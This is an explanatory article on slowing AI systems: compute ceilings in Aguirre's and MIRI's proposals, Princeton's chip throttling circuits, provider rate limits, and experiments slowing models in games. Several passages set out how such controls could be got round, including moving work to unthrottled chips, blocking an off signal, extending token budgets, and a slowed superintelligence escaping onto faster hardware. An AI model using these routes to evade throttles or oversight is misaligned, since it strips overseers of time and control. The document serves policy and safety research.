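Aguirre concedes that falling hardware costs will weaken the limits over time. He cites a study in which the cost of a given level of performance fell by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, he estimates in *Close the Gates*, a top consumer graphics card could reach 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in about a decade. The higher 2025 limits give regulators much more time, because on the same trend a consumer card would take more than 20 years to reach the reporting threshold and about 35 to reach the ceiling.

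Better algorithms are a more urgent problem. In the same study, the computation needed for a given result in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and Aguirre admits that if the same trend held for the most capable AI systems, a limit on computation "would not be a useful one for very long". Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3 a year for language models. After five years at that rate, a developer could train an equally capable model with 1/243 of the computation. To keep covering the same capabilities, a regulator would have to lower a threshold of 1,000 chips to about four.

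Aguirre's remedy is to let the international agency lower the limits. Scher and colleagues doubt that this can work for more than a few years, because the limits would eventually reach ordinary computers. They would instead ban most research into better training algorithms and more efficient chips. Their remedy is more consistent, but governments would have to police what scientists study as well as what data centres do.

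The two proposals also differ on whether chips can enforce limits yet. Aguirre says the relevant chips already contain the hardware for a first version of this enforcement, and points out that Apple can lock a stolen phone remotely. Scher and colleagues answer that owners could refuse to install the new firmware, and that current chips probably have flaws that would let owners bypass monitoring. They expect it to take another two to five years to develop controls that can withstand a capable state. Until then, they would station inspectors in data centres.

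Scher and colleagues are more convincing on this point. A lock on an AI chip would have to withstand a company or government that owns the chip and has billions of dollars at stake, whereas a phone lock has to stop a thief. But the ceiling may not need locks. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000. Inspectors could therefore enforce the 10²⁰ ceiling by visiting a small number of very large buildings. The reporting threshold depends much more on the locks because it applies at about 1,000 chips.

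Privacy is another objection. Aguirre acknowledges that such control looks a lot like nationalising computation. He replies that the governor would monitor how much computation a company uses, but not its data or models. This limits the intrusion but makes it harder to tell which clusters are working together.

If only one country adopted the ceiling, it would risk falling behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A running limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is less restrictive than a pause, but the companies with the largest clusters would lose the most, and governments see those companies as national champions.

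### No limit on inference in the MIRI draft

No government appears to have limited how fast AI systems may run. The closest American precedent that Aguirre cites is a 2023 executive order, since rescinded, that required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP but set no cap.

The MIRI draft is stricter than Aguirre's plan in most respects. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of his limit, and require approval for those above 10²². Clusters more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in declared, monitored facilities. But Scher and colleagues set no ceiling on the rate of inference, so companies could keep running existing models as fast as they liked. Even a cluster of 16 H100s, which could operate outside the monitored facilities, could in theory run the example model at about 80,000 tokens a second, enough for 16,000 streams at human pace.

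Article VII of the draft allows inspectors to restrict chips' FLOP/s. The restriction is meant to distinguish permitted inference from secret training, so it would slow a model only as a side effect.

Scher and colleagues did not restrict inference, partly to preserve the economic value of existing AI. They also thought it was not obvious that running the models of August 2025 would speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They thought it was much harder to check that an existing model is not doing dangerous work than to check that nobody is training a new one. A rate limit avoids some of that difficulty, because an inspector can count operations without knowing what they are for.

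They add that governments would also have to control inference once running a model could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. AI systems have since taken on more of that research, so by this reasoning the case for limiting inference is stronger now than when they wrote the draft.

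## Slowing a model inside the chip: the Princeton design of 2026

Aguirre's plan included a speed limit for individual models but did not specify a mechanism. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes one. Ma, Forzani, Lauren Malek and David Wentzlaff, all at Princeton University, designed four small circuits that slow an AI chip by restricting its access to data. The chip runs at full speed until it receives a signal, then slows down within a fraction of a millisecond.

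Ma and Forzani wanted an adjustable control that an AI system could not reach. Training and filters shape what a model writes, but they leave its abilities intact and people often get round them. Access permissions are stronger, but an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, needs broad permissions to be useful and could misuse them. It also runs in the same software as the rules that restrict it. Hardware is harder to tamper with, but the existing proposals are blunt. Export controls keep powerful chips from certain buyers, and a kill switch stops everything on a chip, including harmless work.

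### Reading the prompt, then writing the answer

A language model handles each request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, note that providers often run the two phases on different servers. (This is Xiaoyu Ma of Google, not Haiyue Ma of Princeton.)

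In prefill, the chip can use each block of parameters on thousands of prompt tokens before it needs the next block, so arithmetic usually limits its speed. In decode, the slow fetching described earlier limits its speed, because the chip uses each block only once for each new token, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

An AI chip has several layers of memory. Each of its many cores has a small, fast store, called shared memory because the tasks on that core share it. All the cores use a larger store, the second-level (L2) cache. The main memory, which is much larger and slower, holds the model's parameters. Data travels from main memory through the L2 cache to the cores, and the Princeton circuits delay it on the way.

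### Four controls

Ma and Forzani compared ten possible controls using AccelSim, a program that simulates a graphics chip cycle by cycle. They modelled Nvidia's A100, the 2020 chip discussed earlier, and ran two large matrix multiplications on it, one typical of prefill and the other of decode. They then chose four controls:

- L2 size: The cache has 16 places, called ways, where it can put a given piece of data. A mask stops new data from entering some of them, leaving two at the deepest setting.
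- L2 latency: A buffer holds each request to the cache for a set number of cycles before letting it through.
- L2 bandwidth: A counter lets each section of the cache send at most one reply every few cycles.
- Shared memory access: Each core's shared memory has 32 banks that can all respond in the same cycle. An extra circuit makes them take turns, so that as few as four can respond at once. Malek developed this idea in her undergraduate thesis, *The AI Kill Switch* (2026).

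The table shows how much speed each phase lost when the simulated chip had one eighth of the resource or eight times the normal latency. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit.

| Control | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode | Added flip-flops | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 80,000 cycles (57 microseconds) |
| L2 latency | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | No figure; starts with the next request |
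| L2 bandwidth | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000 to 7,000 cycles (4 to 5 microseconds) |
| Shared memory access | 63% | 17% | None | About 5,000 cycles (4 microseconds) |

The settling times are for prefill. (The paper gives 80,000 cycles as about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1,410 million cycles a second it is 57 microseconds.) The L2 size control takes longest to settle because data already in the closed-off ways stays usable until the chip replaces it. These times are all negligible next to the seconds or minutes a model spends on a request.

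Of the four circuits, only the L2 latency control slows writing (decode) much. During decode, the chip has little other work to do while it waits for data, so a longer wait delays everything, whereas during prefill it has plenty of arithmetic to do. A smaller cache slows prefill more than decode, because prefill reuses the same data many times and has to keep fetching it from main memory. An overseer who wanted to limit a model's serial speed would therefore depend on the latency control. It is also the only circuit without a measured settling time, because the simulator's running count of instructions did not show the slowdown until the end of the calculation.

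The circuits are tiny compared with a chip such as the Nvidia H100, which has 80 billion transistors. Ma and Forzani reused mechanisms that processor designers already know, such as Intel's method of dividing a cache between programs, so that the circuits would be cheap for chipmakers to design and test.

The researchers also wanted to avoid slowing other work on the chip. They tested the controls on six ordinary programs, including scientific calculations and graphics, and most slowed far less than the language model did. One physics simulation was an exception because, like the language model, it relied on shared memory. Switching off cores, however, slowed nearly every program.

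The team also passed over clock speed as a fine control because changing it would slow other programs. But that matters little in a data centre that runs only language models. Slowing the clock of the chip's internal network might be more useful there, because it slows both reading and writing. Cutting that clock to one eighth reduced the speed of prefill, when the model reads its input, by 87 percent and the speed of decode, when it writes its output, by 59 percent.

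### From two multiplications to a whole model

To estimate the effect on a full pass, which involves more than two multiplications, Ma and Forzani added up the simulated running times of the five main operations in three models (DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B). The losses were close to those in the table because the large matrix multiplications all responded in nearly the same way and took up most of the running time.

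The attention operation relates the new token to the earlier ones, using stored results called the key-value cache. During decode, it was far less sensitive to L2 latency than the multiplications were. Attention barely affected the total because the simulated conversations were short, with an average of 2,048 tokens and a maximum of 4,096.

Agents often work with much more text than that. *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts* (2026) measured a case in which attention took almost 80 percent of the running time at 256,000 tokens. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) calculates that, at 244,000 tokens, attention takes 80 to 97.5 percent of decode time in models that attend to every earlier token and 24 to 90 percent in models that first select the relevant tokens.

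This could remove much of the throttle's effect. Suppose attention takes 80 percent of the time and the L2 latency control does not slow it. If everything else runs five times slower, each token takes 0.8 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 times as long, so the model loses 44 percent of its speed instead of 80 percent. The real loss would be somewhat larger, since attention is not completely immune. A control on main memory would probably work better for long texts. Ma and Forzani found that narrowing the connection to main memory reduced decode speed by 51 percent, but they did not include this method among their four.

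Batching causes a similar problem. The decode test handled 128 streams of text at once. As the batch grows, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and decode starts to behave like prefill. In the simulation, the other three controls became more effective than the L2 latency control somewhere between 512 and 1,024 streams. At 4,096, the L2 control slowed the multiplications by only about 3 percent. An operator whose chips had enough memory could keep most of its total output by running many more copies together, although each copy would write slowly. The overseer could respond by turning on the controls meant for prefill, but would have to know what the chip was doing.

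*SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, also found that the bottleneck in each phase shifts with batch size and prompt length. No single setting would slow every model by the same amount. Separate servers for the two phases would make choosing a setting easier, since an overseer could use one for reading and another for writing.

Combining controls could slow a chip further. Two controls that each halve its speed would leave a quarter of it if their effects were independent. Most pairs slowed the chip less than independent effects would, because both controls delayed the same data. A few pairs slowed it more. In prefill, for example, a smaller cache sends more requests to main memory, so slowing main memory as well has a larger effect.

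The simulation also covered only one chip. Ma and Patterson point out that large models now need several chips, which exchange frequent small messages. If those messages took 30 percent of the time and the throttle did not slow them, a fivefold slowdown of the rest would make the whole system 3.8 times slower. Ma and Forzani acknowledge that the exact losses may differ on newer chips, but they expect the general pattern to hold because nearly all graphics chips have the same kinds of memory.

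### Still faster than a reader

At the full 80 percent loss, a model that normally writes 100 tokens a second would write 20, which is still four times human pace and too fast for anyone to read along. The ordinary leading models of late 2026, which write 45 to 80 tokens a second, would slow to between 9 and 16, still too fast for a careful reader to keep up.

Slowing a stream of 100 tokens per second to human pace would take a 95 percent cut in speed, which Ma and Forzani did not simulate. Eight times the normal latency made decode five times slower. If running time keeps rising linearly with latency, the required twentyfold slowdown would need about 34 times the normal latency. This would take very little extra circuitry, because doubling the longest possible delay adds only one flip-flop to each of the cache's 40 sections. The design might therefore be able to hold a model to human pace,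 but this extrapolates far beyond the tested range.

A model's reading speed is even further from human pace. In theory, one H100 could process about 5,000 prompt tokens a second with the example model used to assess Aguirre's ceiling. After an 80 percent cut, the chip could still process about 1,000 a second, 200 times as fast as a person can read. A throttled agent could therefore search a company's files much faster than anyone could check what it found.

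The L2 latency control might not slow diffusion models such as Mercury 2 at all. They work on many tokens at once, and Ma and Patterson list arithmetic as the models' only main bottleneck. The prefill controls would be more likely to slow them.

The design gives people more time to react. An 80 percent cut in speed would stretch an agent's one-hour attack on a computer network to five hours, if the model's own computation accounted for the full hour. That could be enough time for a security team to disconnect the agent.

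### "Slower or weaker"

Ma and Forzani argue that throttling leaves an AI system two options. It can produce work of the same quality more slowly, which gives people time to investigate, or keep its speed by switching to a weaker model, which reduces the threat. They add that software cannot get around the limit. A capable model might rewrite the low-level programs that run its calculations, but the programs in the simulation already adapt well to the hardware, so rewriting them would gain little.

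That covers the calculations but doesn't stop an operator from finding ways to need fewer of them. A model that reasons more tersely can finish the same task in fewer tokens. Speculative decoding gets more text out of each delayed pass, so an operator who was not already using it might bring a throttled stream back up from 20 tokens a second to 40. Switching to a smaller model does not always make a system safer, because a small model may be good enough to write fraudulent emails.

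A bigger gap in the argument is that it covers only the throttled chip. If the operator, or an agent with access to other computers, can move the work to a chip without the circuits, the system need not become slower or weaker. An operator with only throttled chips could recover its total output by using five times as many. Each copy would still be slow unless the operator also spread the model over more chips.

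Unthrottled chips will be common for years, because nobody can add these circuits to existing chips. Chipmakers also have little reason to build them into new ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that strengthening a chip's security features may mean delaying or replacing the whole chip, which goes against the maker's commercial interests. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms for regulating AI and found enforcement built into chips among the least mature. The Princeton design makes the engineering look easier, but governments would probably have to require it, as Aguirre proposes to do with chip licensing.

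Customers also pay extra for speed, as with Anthropic's *Fast mode*. OpenAI's *Fast mode* costs twice the standard rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. A provider that permanently throttled its chips by 80 percent would need about five times as many to produce the same output, and its product would be slower.

Here an emergency throttle has an advantage over a permanent cap. It adds almost no overhead while it is off, so a provider could install it without becoming less competitive.

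### Who pulls the lever

Ma and Forzani leave open who should trigger the throttle and on what evidence. They treat detecting a misbehaving AI system as a separate research problem, and say AI safety researchers have been discussing when to intervene and who should have the authority. Their contribution is the mechanism, which could work with any detection method.

The Princeton researchers sketch two possibilities. A detector on the chip could classify the model's behaviour, which would keep the whole process inside the hardware, but this depends on progress in understanding what goes on inside models. Alternatively, a trusted authority could send a signal from outside, cryptographically signed so that nobody can forge it.

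For the signature, they cite Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which describes a more drastic control. Petrie would put thousands of tiny security blocks in each chip, each guarding an essential function. As in Aguirre's scheme, each block needs regular licences to keep working. It generates a random number for each request and accepts only a licence made for that number, so nobody can reuse an old one. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Petrie also leaves open who decides, though he suggests national regulators or the members of an international agreement.

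Petrie made the chip stop by default because an "off" signal can't be reliably sent to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. The same problem affects a Princeton throttle that waits for an outside signal. A signature prevents someone from forging the signal but not from blocking it. Ma and Forzani recognise that an AI system or a person might try to block the signal, but they do not explain how the chip should respond if no signal arrives.

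The two designs could work together. A chip whose licence ran out could slow to a fifth of its speed instead of stopping. But Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't disable legitimate users' chips. An authority that declined to renew a licence might therefore have to wait days for the chip to slow, far longer than the circuits need. Even with a direct signal, people would probably take minutes or hours to notice a problem and agree to act, so cutting microseconds from the settling time makes little difference.

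The best reason for a throttle is that evidence about an AI system's intentions is usually uncertain. An overseer who would hesitate to shut down a paying customer's work on a vague suspicion might be willing to slow it. But halving the speed to double the overseer's time also halves the output, and a fivefold delay cuts output by 80 percent, which many customers would find almost as bad as a shutdown.

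A false alarm would also slow other customers' requests on the same chip, because all the cores share the L2 cache that the L2 controls act on. In a batch of 128, one suspicious request would hold up 127 others unless the provider first moved it to another chip. The shared memory control can target individual cores, but it has little effect on writing.

### Quotas and reasoning budgets

AI companies already throttle their customers in software. These limits are expressed in tokens and minutes, like a safety cap, but companies built them for other purposes.

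The most common limit is a quota on how many tokens a customer may use per minute. OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives these reasons for its quotas: preventing abuse such as flooding the service with requests, sharing access fairly and managing server load. Anthropic's *Rate limits* also refers to misuse and capacity. Both companies set quotas for a whole organisation, however many copies of a model it runs, and OpenAI also sets them for individual projects.

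The quotas are far too high to hold AI work to human timescales. Anthropic's standard limit for Claude Opus 5.5 is 400,000 output tokens a minute on its lowest regular tier and 2 million on its Scale tier. The lower limit is about 6,700 tokens a second, enough for more than 1,300 streams at human pace, and the Scale limit is enough for more than 6,600. Customers can request higher limits.

A token quota resembles a total-compute cap on one customer. Running extra copies doesn't get round it, because they all draw on the same allowance. But the quota doesn't slow any copy until the organisation reaches the limit, and an organisation running a single copy will never come near it. A customer could also get round the quota by opening accounts with several providers. Nor does the quota apply to a provider's internal use, where much of the AI work on AI research takes place.

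Limits on how quickly usage may grow are closer to a safety measure. Anthropic caps how far an organisation can exceed its recent peak from one minute to the next. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about an hour and a half. These rules protect servers from surges, but they could also delay a runaway group of agents long enough for someone to notice. OpenAI also suggests that customers consider manually reviewing any of their users who exceed a set limit, which is a mild form of review pacing.

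Limits on reasoning length work differently. Anthropic's *Effort* describes a setting with up to five levels, from low to max, that controls how many tokens Claude uses on a response. Anthropic offers it so that customers can trade thoroughness against speed and cost, and calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At lower levels, Claude still thinks about sufficiently hard problems, but less than at higher levels. A separate setting, max_tokens, sets a hard limit on the reasoning and answer combined.

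Neither setting changes how fast the model thinks. A copy that writes 80 tokens a second could reason for 500 seconds with a limit of 40,000 tokens, but would have to finish within 50 seconds with a limit of 4,000. The tighter limit therefore makes it ready to act sooner. Anthropic recommends low effort for simple tasks that need the best speed, so customers limit reasoning partly to get results sooner.

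A short token budget can still help with safety, because it may prevent a model from solving a problem that needs a long chain of reasoning, and it leaves reviewers less to check. A person needs about 13 minutes to read 4,000 tokens and more than two hours to read 40,000. But reviewers benefit only if they can see the reasoning, and Anthropic counts reasoning towards the limit even when the service does not return it to the customer. The hard limit also applies to each response separately, so an agent that runs out of tokens can save its notes and continue in a new request at the same speed.

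## Slowing a language model in StarCraft II, and later tests against the clock

A throttle like the Princeton design gives people more time to react, but it is less clear how much it weakens the AI system itself. In 2024 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, argued that slowing a highly capable AI would make it much easier to control. They then tested part of the idea by slowing a language model in the strategy game StarCraft II.

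### Quality times speed times number of agents

The proposal, *Slowed ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), combines Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence in one equation:

Total intelligence = quality × speed × number of agents

If the equation holds, developers could build a system much smarter than a person and compensate by running it slowly. A system with ten times human quality at a tenth of human speed would equal one person.

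The author imagines a plant that takes 30 or 40 years to produce a theory as good as relativity, which took Einstein about ten. People could check the work as it progressed and step in before the system improved itself beyond their control. The author chose to vary speed partly because the AI researcher Paul Christiano had already proposed varying the number of agents. In Christiano's scheme, iterated amplification, a group of trustworthy AI systems helps to align a single smarter one. Yudkowsky doubted that the good behaviour would survive the process.

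The author thought slow chips were not enough and wanted to run AI on materials that nobody could speed up past a certain point, such as DNA, enzymes or oscillating chemical reactions. One commenter thought it would be easier to slow down ordinary computers, but acknowledged that an AI running on DNA could not simply copy itself to another machine or raise its own speed. The author agreed that ordinary computers would do for experiments. The author also expected developers to begin training on fast modern hardware and move the system to the slow material later. A version that runs on fast chips would then exist from the start, which weakens the advantage of using DNA or similar materials.

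The equation is doubtful. If the three factors multiply, enough speed can make up for any lack of quality, yet few people believe that a chimpanzee with a million years to think would discover relativity. The author raises this example too and leaves the question open. The same problem applies to supervisors, who might study a much cleverer system's move for a week and still not see what it was for.

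Quality also depends on speed when there is a deadline. Reasoning models get better answers by writing more tokens, so a slowed model that must answer within a minute can write fewer of them and will probably answer worse. Without a deadline, it gives the same answer later. The equation has no term for the deadline, although the deadline matters more than any other factor in the experiments.

The author at first distinguished a slowed AI from a "boxed" one, which people try to confine but which stays clever enough to escape. After the StarCraft experiment, the author conceded that slow hardware alone would not contain a superintelligence, because it would eventually find a way onto faster machines. The author still claimed that slowness could give weaker minds enough time to supervise a stronger one.

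### Ten games at each delay

In StarCraft II, players gather minerals, build bases and fight at the same time. A research team built a text version in 2023 so language models could play. Software summarises the state of the game, the model writes an assessment and a list of orders, and the game carries out the orders one by one.

In the 2023 study, the game paused while the model thought, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo won 11 of 20 games against the built-in opponent at level 5 ("hard"). When the LessWrong author let the game keep running while the model thought, the model's win rate at that level fell to zero, so the author used the weakest opponent, level 1 ("very easy"), for the main experiment.

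GPT-3.5 Turbo took 6.153 seconds on average to respond. The author added a delay to each response, from zero to five times that average, and ran ten games at each setting. The last column of the table gives the exact 95 percent confidence interval for each result, which is the range of true win rates consistent with it.

| Added delay | Average response time | Wins out of 10 | 95% confidence interval |
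|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.2 seconds | 10 | 69–100% |
| 100% | 12.3 seconds | 10 | 69–100% |
| 200% | 18.5 seconds | 9 | 55–100% |
| 300% | 24.6 seconds | 7 | 35–93% |
| 400% | 30.8 seconds | 2 | 3–56% |
| 500% | 36.9 seconds | 0 | 0–31% |

The overall decline is almost certainly real. If delay made no difference, a split as extreme as ten wins against none would occur about once in 90,000 tries. But ten games are too few to show where the model starts to fail. Even the steepest drop, from seven wins to two, would occur about 7 percent of the time between two settings with the same true win rate.

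GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to have made some poor decisions, although the author concluded that it made the right ones throughout and lost only because it was slow. In one published turn, almost 14 minutes into a game, the model had 12,120 unspent minerals and an army of 32 workers, but it described the game as being in its early stage. It correctly called for more troops, but four of its ten orders were to train more workers. Delay probably added to the unspent minerals by limiting how many orders the model could give, but a better player would have made better use of those orders.

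The delays also didn't slow the model to human pace. One published answer from early in a game is about 230 words, or some 310 tokens, and at the longest delay an answer of that length would arrive at about 8 tokens a second. A human beginner can usually beat the weakest opponent without thinking faster than that, because people don't write 230 words before each batch of orders.

The result is also difficult to apply to safety because the winner was a simple program that follows fixed rules and reacts at machine speed, not a person. This is good evidence for automatic safeguards, such as software that disconnects an AI system when it breaks a rule, but weak evidence about human supervisors. The StarCraft games also had no supervisor. The author had earlier suggested a more relevant test, in which a small, fast model would supervise a larger, slowed one on a task too hard for the small model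 to supervise at equal speed.

### A player that never learned to be slow

One commenter objected that the experiment would make slowed AI look safer than it is, because GPT-3.5 Turbo had never learned to play slowly. A player used to long delays would build defences that fire without orders, and would concentrate on its economy and long-term plans instead of directing individual fights. The commenter compared the experiment to taking the queen away from Stockfish, a leading chess program, which plays badly without a queen partly because it has never trained for that situation. To measure how much slowness itself weakens play, researchers would have to train agents at many different speeds, preferably in a much simpler game such as Pong.

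The author replied that this might be true of models whose skill comes mainly from training, but not of future reasoning models. A good enough reasoner could notice that it was too slow and work out a suitable strategy by itself. That would make an untrained model a fairer test, but it would weaken the case for slowing AI down, since a system that adapts to a delay loses less from it.

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* that reasoning models did not adapt well. They used three games: crossing a busy road, guiding a snake to food, and cooking with a partner. To keep the results independent of hardware, they measured time in tokens. The game advanced one step whenever the model had written a set number of tokens, whether or not it had chosen an action. As they cut the allowance from 32,000 tokens a step to 4,000, the average score of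 the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 fell from 0.92 to 0.05, where 1 is the best score reached. The model kept following plans it had made before the situation changed.

R1 did much better when Wen and colleagues paired it with a second model, DeepSeek V3. While R1 kept planning, V3 read the unfinished plan and chose an action before each step ended. The pair's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58. In a test with real clocks, where the game advanced every six minutes and the models wrote about 21 tokens a second, the pair scored 0.88, 0.45 and 0.89 in the three games, against 0.12, 0.04 and 0.00 for R1 alone.

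*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the test the commenter wanted. The researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on versions of the road-crossing and snake games. Some copies learned in games that paused while they reasoned, while others learned in games that kept moving, saw each change as they reasoned, and had less and less time as training went on. The researchers then cut the time between steps from 400 tokens to 50, which has the same effect as making the model eight times slower.

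| Method | Reward lost on familiar tasks | Reward lost on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in a game that waits | At least 97% | At least 97% |
| The same model in the two-part arrangement of Wen and colleagues | 60% | 52% |
| Trained to answer within a fixed token limit | 43% | 54% |
| Trained against the clock | 18% | 31% |

The commenter was largely right. Lack of practice at being slow caused most of the loss, although practice did not remove all of it. On the hardest setting of a new road-crossing task, the model that had trained with the game paused during its thinking never won. It made no logical errors, but a car hit it every time while it was thinking. The model trained against the clock won 69 percent of its games.

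Practising in a moving game accounted for much of the gain. In the snake game at the hardest setting, this practice alone raised the score on familiar tasks from 0.02 to 0.55, while all three training techniques together raised it to 0.85. Schneider and colleagues tested only one small model in simple games, so the exact losses may not be the same in larger systems.

At human pace, 4,000 tokens take 13 minutes and 50 tokens take ten seconds. A capped model without the right training might therefore struggle in a world that changes every 13 minutes, while a trained one might cope with changes every ten seconds. The comparison is rough because the games and models differ, but a regulator who tested an untrained model could badly overestimate how much a cap would weaken it once trained.

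### How much a delay costs

Whether a slow answer is useful depends on how soon the situation changes. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) measures this with simulated office and factory tasks, such as deciding when to pause a call recorder because a customer is reading out card details. The software acts on the model's latest answer until a new one arrives, and the score is the share of time that the answer in use is correct.

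For a model that always judges correctly, they derive a simple formula:

Share of time correct = 1 − L/D

L is the delay before an answer takes effect, and D is the average time between changes in the correct decision. The formula holds as long as L is shorter than every interval between changes.

GPT-6 Astra at its lowest reasoning setting came very close to this ideal. It made the right decision 99.9 percent of the time when delay didn't count, and its typical response time was 2.35 seconds. In the slowest version of the test, the tasks updated every 8 seconds and the correct decision changed about every 21. The formula predicts a score of 89 percent at that pace, and Astra scored 87.5, the best of the six main models tested. Across all speeds, from half a second to 8 seconds per update, Astra averaged only 49.5 percent. Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of options instead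 of writing text, averaged 58.5 percent because it answered in 0.23 seconds, although its judgment was right only 62 percent of the time.

A fivefold slowdown would raise Astra's delay to nearly 12 seconds. If the formula still roughly held, Astra would then be right less than half the time on tasks that change every 21 seconds. The same delay would lower its accuracy by about a third of a percent on a decision that changes once an hour.

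Running more copies of the model would not help much with this kind of delay. Lin and Wang sent a new request at every update, even if the model was still working on earlier ones, so several copies could work at once. Answers arrived more often, but each was still based on the situation more than two seconds earlier.

*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 models of various sizes in a trading simulation that gave better prices to faster traders. A model with 14 billion parameters made a daily return of 23 percent when it answered in 801 milliseconds, but 17 percent when more precise arithmetic, which barely improves its answers, slowed it to 1,302 milliseconds. A model half the size answered in under 400 milliseconds and lost money because it traded badly. The data covered only two stocks on a single day, so the size of the returns means little, but the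 ranking shows that a slower trader can beat a faster one by making better decisions.

In the fighting game Street Fighter, the best model tested had 3 billion parameters and answered in 195 milliseconds. The game accepts only about five actions a second, so answering in less than 200 milliseconds gave no further benefit. A cap would likewise make no difference to a task that moves more slowly than the capped model.

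Delay also hurt models' performance in other game tests, with some exceptions. *ROAR* (2026) reports that in a shooting game, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.82 to 0.23 as the researchers shortened the time between game steps, while the share of enemy shots that hit it rose from 0.31 to 0.89. *Orak* (2025) tested three models in StarCraft with and without pausing the game while they responded. At the hard level, all three scored zero once the pauses were removed. At the easy level, GPT-4o kept a perfect score without pauses despite taking 27 seconds a step, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini did not, although it took only 20 seconds.

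*Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (2026) found that a tiny model built for the shooting game Doom survived longer in the game than language models thousands of times its size. The tiny model responded in 29 milliseconds, while the language models took between 0.6 and 27 seconds. This is weaker evidence about speed, because the tiny model was specialized for Doom and some of the language models played only three or five games.

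### A slow teacher and a fast student

A slow system can also do its thinking before the contest starts. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response, on six kinds of video game. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six when the games paused for it to respond. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

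The researchers then made GPT-6.1-sol Jev's teacher:

1. Jev plays a set of games, and the teacher studies its failures.
2. The teacher returns to saved moments from those games and tries out other moves with the game paused or slowed.
3. It writes short instructions, and Jev tries them in live play while the teacher revises them.
4. The researchers keep the new instructions only if they raise Jev's score on a separate set of games.

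After two rounds, Jev's average score on games that neither model had practised on rose to 24.19. The teacher gave no help during play. Its instructions also raised the average scores of three other models. When the teacher only read about Jev's failures and wrote instructions without trying anything out, Jev's score did not improve.

A speed cap on the smartest model would have done little to prevent this. GPT-6.1-sol was far too slow to play, yet it nearly doubled the score of a fast model that could play. Lin and Wang found a similar benefit from slow corrections during a task. A fast model scored 63 percent by itself and 69 percent when Astra's later answers could correct it, though they calculated the combined score from separate recordings instead of running the two models together. A cap would have to cover the fast model too in order to limit what the two can do together.

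The fast partner can also be an ordinary program instead of an AI model. Wen and colleagues had R1 write a program to choose its moves. This helped in the road-crossing game, where a simple rule works well, but in the other two games the program did worse than R1 choosing its own actions. Even so, a capped model could spend a week writing an attack program that then runs at full machine speed. People would have that week to discover the program, but the cap would not give them any extra time once the program started.

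### Work that can wait

Most of the dangerous abilities that worry researchers do not depend on split-second reactions. Kang and colleagues name programming, mathematics and product recommendation as tasks where slow answers are acceptable if they are good. They say the environment in such tasks changes little while the model thinks, so a slowed model should take longer but perform about as well.

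Planning usually belongs in this group. Someone who intends to break into a company's network can study it for months, and a plan that takes five times as long to write will still work if the weakness it relies on hasn't been fixed. A slowdown helps defenders only if they know that someone is planning an attack and use the extra time to look for the plan or fix the weakness.

How much a speed cap limits persuasion depends on the medium. A slowed model could not hold a natural telephone conversation if each reply took 20 seconds, so a cap might prevent some live fraud. But the reader of an email cannot tell whether it took one second or ten minutes to write. A model working at human pace would write a 300-word message in about 80 seconds, faster than most people could.

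Research lies somewhere in between. A model slowed fivefold would take five weeks to do a week's reasoning, but the resulting proof or design would be just as good. Experiments also take time that does not depend on the model's speed. If a project takes one day of reasoning and six days of waiting for a laboratory, a fivefold slowdown stretches it from seven days to eleven.

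## Many slow agents instead of one fast one

A developer under a serial-speed cap could try to make up the lost time by dividing the work among many slow copies. Extra copies helped little on the quickly changing tasks in *StreamDecisionBench*, but they should help much more on a job with a hundred separate parts.

### What 1,000 copies can win back

The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave his name to the standard formula. Suppose N copies can divide a share p of a job equally among themselves, while one copy has to do the rest alone. Compared with a single copy doing everything,

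Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

The terms 1 − p and p/N are the times for the undivided and divided parts, as fractions of the time one copy would need for the whole job. If 1,000 copies run at human pace and 95 percent of the job is divisible, they finish about 20 times as fast as one copy, since 1 / (0.05 + 0.00095) ≈ 19.6. If only half of the job is divisible, they finish about twice as fast.

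| Divisible share (p) | Speed-up with 1,000 copies | Limit with any number of copies | Human-pace copies needed to match one copy at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 | No number is enough |
| 90% | 9.9 | 10 | No number is enough |
| 95% | 19.6 | 20 | 19 |
| 99% | 91 | 100 | 11 |

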